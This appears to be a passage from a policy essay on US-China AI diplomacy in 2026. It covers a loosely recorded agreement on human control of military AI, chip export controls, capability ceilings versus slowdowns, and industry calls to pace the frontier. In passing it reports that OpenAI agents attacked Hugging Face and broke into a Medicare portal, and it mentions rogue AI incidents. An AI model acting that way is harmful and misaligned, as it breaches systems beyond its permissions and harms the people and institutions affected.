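An air defence system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than people can react would break the first version but might comply with the other two. The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from a machine's list is involved in every strike, even if he has no time to question any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

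VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but not specific to military decisions. Udinmwen noted on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

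The 2026 Shenzhen understanding covers more than the nuclear commitment of 2024 but binds the two governments less. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, so each knows what the other accepted in public. For the 2026 understanding, China has one American official's account from a television interview, and either side could later say that it meant something narrower. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the Chinese account of the meeting lists none.

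| Commitment | Where it is recorded | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launches, 2024 | Both governments' statements | One use |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' statements | Nothing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' statements | Nothing |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's remarks | Some uses |

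Nothing in the table would stop a company or an army from building a more capable system. Meanwhile, the United States was expanding its use of military AI. On 30 September, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

The agreements may still be useful. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the September steps mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. A government that has seen its rival honestly report an embarrassing incident also has some reason to believe the rival's next report, and any later limit would depend on that trust.

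### Why Washington wants to stay ahead

Bessent told an audience in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026)). His description matches a winner-takes-all contest, the case in which restraint is hardest in the race models.

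After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also argued that Chinese models were being used for cyberattacks, and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, slowing those laboratories would make the United States less safe even if nobody built superintelligence. Mozilla's experience supports part of this argument, since it fixed far more security bugs once it had advanced models to look for them. But Bessent overstated his case when he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack" came from Chinese models. It was OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal.

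A ceiling on capabilities would also threaten the American lead. If both countries had to stop at the same level, American companies would reach it first, and Chinese companies would catch up about seven months later, on Finke's estimate. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to reject even a perfectly verified ceiling, unless it fears AI above the ceiling more than it values the lead.

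Trump objects partly to who would make the rules. In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", VOA reported. Yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd). The two remarks are consistent if he wants each country to write its own modest rules. Two governments could in principle limit AI by passing similar laws without a treaty. But a limit strict enough to matter would stop companies from building the products that investors expect to generate those trillions.

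### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump does. Xi told him in Washington that their countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). These statements don't commit China to a limit on AI capabilities. A government can sincerely want people to control AI and still believe that its engineers will learn to control each new system as they build it.

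When Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to slow down, the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" intended to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Both accusations could be right, each about a different kind of limit.

A fixed ceiling helps the country that is behind, because the leader has to stop and wait. A general slowdown helps the leader. If both countries halved their speed, China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the level of today's best American models, and the United States would stay just as far ahead in capability. So China has good reason to distrust calls for a general slowdown, and the United States has good reason to distrust a ceiling. A ceiling combined with a delay might satisfy both, for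 instance if American companies stopped immediately but each further step required both countries to be ready. That would give China time to catch up, but only as far as both governments would accept.

China also had reason to doubt that the cooperation Amodei described was meant to last. He argued that stricter rules would require the United States and China to cooperate, but he warned in the same essay that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power.

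The Chinese government has made it harder for others to offer it a better deal. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, says China has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, so the United States has shaped many of the proposed topics. According to Quartz, China had asked for technical talks instead of political ones. Technical talks can establish how to test a model, but only political leaders can decide what should happen if a model fails the test.

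### The quarrel over chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. American export controls already prevented Chinese companies from buying the best ones. The most advanced chip they could buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. But they could still rent better chips in data centres abroad, and the new rule was meant to stop this.

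Washington saw the rule as closing an obvious loophole, but Beijing saw the United States as asking for cooperation on AI risks while trying to keep China weak in AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

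The controls could in theory help bring about a capability limit, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. This would resemble Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which a leader hands over older technology and the laggard stops racing. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips, a more advanced Nvidia line, in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. He does not appear to have asked for any limit on AI in exchange, so the sale would fulfil only the leader's side of the bargain.

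The controls also make a future limit harder to verify. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to count chips from Chinese factories as well as from the few companies that now supply most of the world. An American tracking system designed around Nvidia's sales would miss the Chinese chips. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that China would want its own chips in any case, and that a country with fewer chips has less to hide, though the second advantage is only temporary.

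The wider trade dispute also puts the AI talks at risk. The tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November. If the truce collapsed, officials might cancel the next AI session. The two governments could protect the incident channel by moving it out of the trade talks, since they would need it most when relations were worst.

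### Suspicion and divided governments

The Center for American Progress (2026), an American think tank, concedes that talks between the United States and China about losing control of AI might seem a "fool's errand" because the two countries trust each other so little. But it argues that the rogue AI incidents of 2026 make such talks urgent. One reason to hold them, according to a Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, is that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrower projects, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing.

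Even officials who trusted each other would struggle to make binding promises. In the United States, no single institution is in charge of testing models, deciding on their release and negotiating with China about the risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies want to run it. In China, responsibility is similarly spread across ministries, security services and the army.

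This confusion can look like bad faith. Suppose American officials ask whether a Chinese laboratory's AI agent caused an outage, and hear nothing for three weeks because two Chinese ministries are arguing about who should reply. The Americans may conclude that China is hiding something. Each government could reduce such mistakes by naming one office that has to answer within a fixed time, even if only to say that it does not know yet.

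Domestic politics adds to the uncertainty. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one economist told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Some Democrats want to go much further than he does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over vastly more capable systems. Congress could pass such a ban, but Trump could veto it, and a ban that covered only American companies would not restrict Chinese ones.

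### The call to pace the frontier

The strongest recent pressure for coordination came from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first of these steps. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, agreed with Amodei. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* also called for coordination.

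Critics of such proposals suspect the leading companies of trying to protect their position, and rules can have this effect. If every new model needed $50 million worth of security and outside testing, that would take 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 50 per cent of a $100 million budget. The rule would hardly affect the largest companies and might shut out a small competitor. Agreements among competitors to develop products more slowly also raise suspicion, because customers may get worse products at higher prices and the agreements may break competition law. China's complaint is a national version of the suspicion that leading companies are protecting their position, with American companies as the incumbents.

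The objection is weaker against a ceiling than against a costly licence. A ceiling holds back the leading companies and lets others catch up, just as it would let China catch up with the United States. The leaders would keep their customers, data centres and brands, but lose the advantage of having the best model. Governments can also exempt small developers, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does.

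Defenders of the proposals point out that a company has little to gain from saying publicly that its own product could be catastrophic. They could also cite the support of Anthropic's competitors, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI and Musk's company are incumbents too. Jacob Coxon is a better witness because he can hardly have been trying to protect Anthropic. He resigned from the company before Amodei's essay appeared and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

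An incumbent might also profit from a rule that the public needs. Governments could deal with this conflict of interest by setting the pace themselves, letting evaluators publish their findings without a company's approval, and charging large developers for the tests that small ones need. Amodei's second step, in which companies coordinate, deserves the most scrutiny. His first step, in which companies let outsiders look at their work, is hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out as long as it stays voluntary.

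### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain. They would be harmed if someone lost control of an advanced system, but they would miss out on the benefits of such systems if the United States and China stopped developing them. The leaders who called for mandatory testing in September, like those who support the Global Call for AI Red Lines, can ask for limits but cannot impose them on laboratories in California or Beijing.

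The easiest agreement for the United States and China may disadvantage other countries. Bessent has repeatedly named one shared aim, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He has also suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities (Yeni Şafak). Rules against the spread of dangerous models would restrict the United States and China little, since both already have such models. A country that wanted to build its own, or relied on models that anyone can download, would give up more. Countries without nuclear weapons objected on similar grounds to rules against the spread of those weapons in the 1960s.

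The rivalry already affects other countries. The November chip rule requires licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator Head Topics. A decision in Washington can therefore change the plans of a government that has invited foreign investors to build data centres. That government may then be reluctant to join a limit that officials in Washington would enforce.

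These countries have some power because AI companies want their customers. A large market such as the European Union could bar any model that had not passed an agreed test, and developers in both leading countries would probably take the test to keep selling there. But such a rule would not cover a system that a company used only internally or that an army kept for itself.
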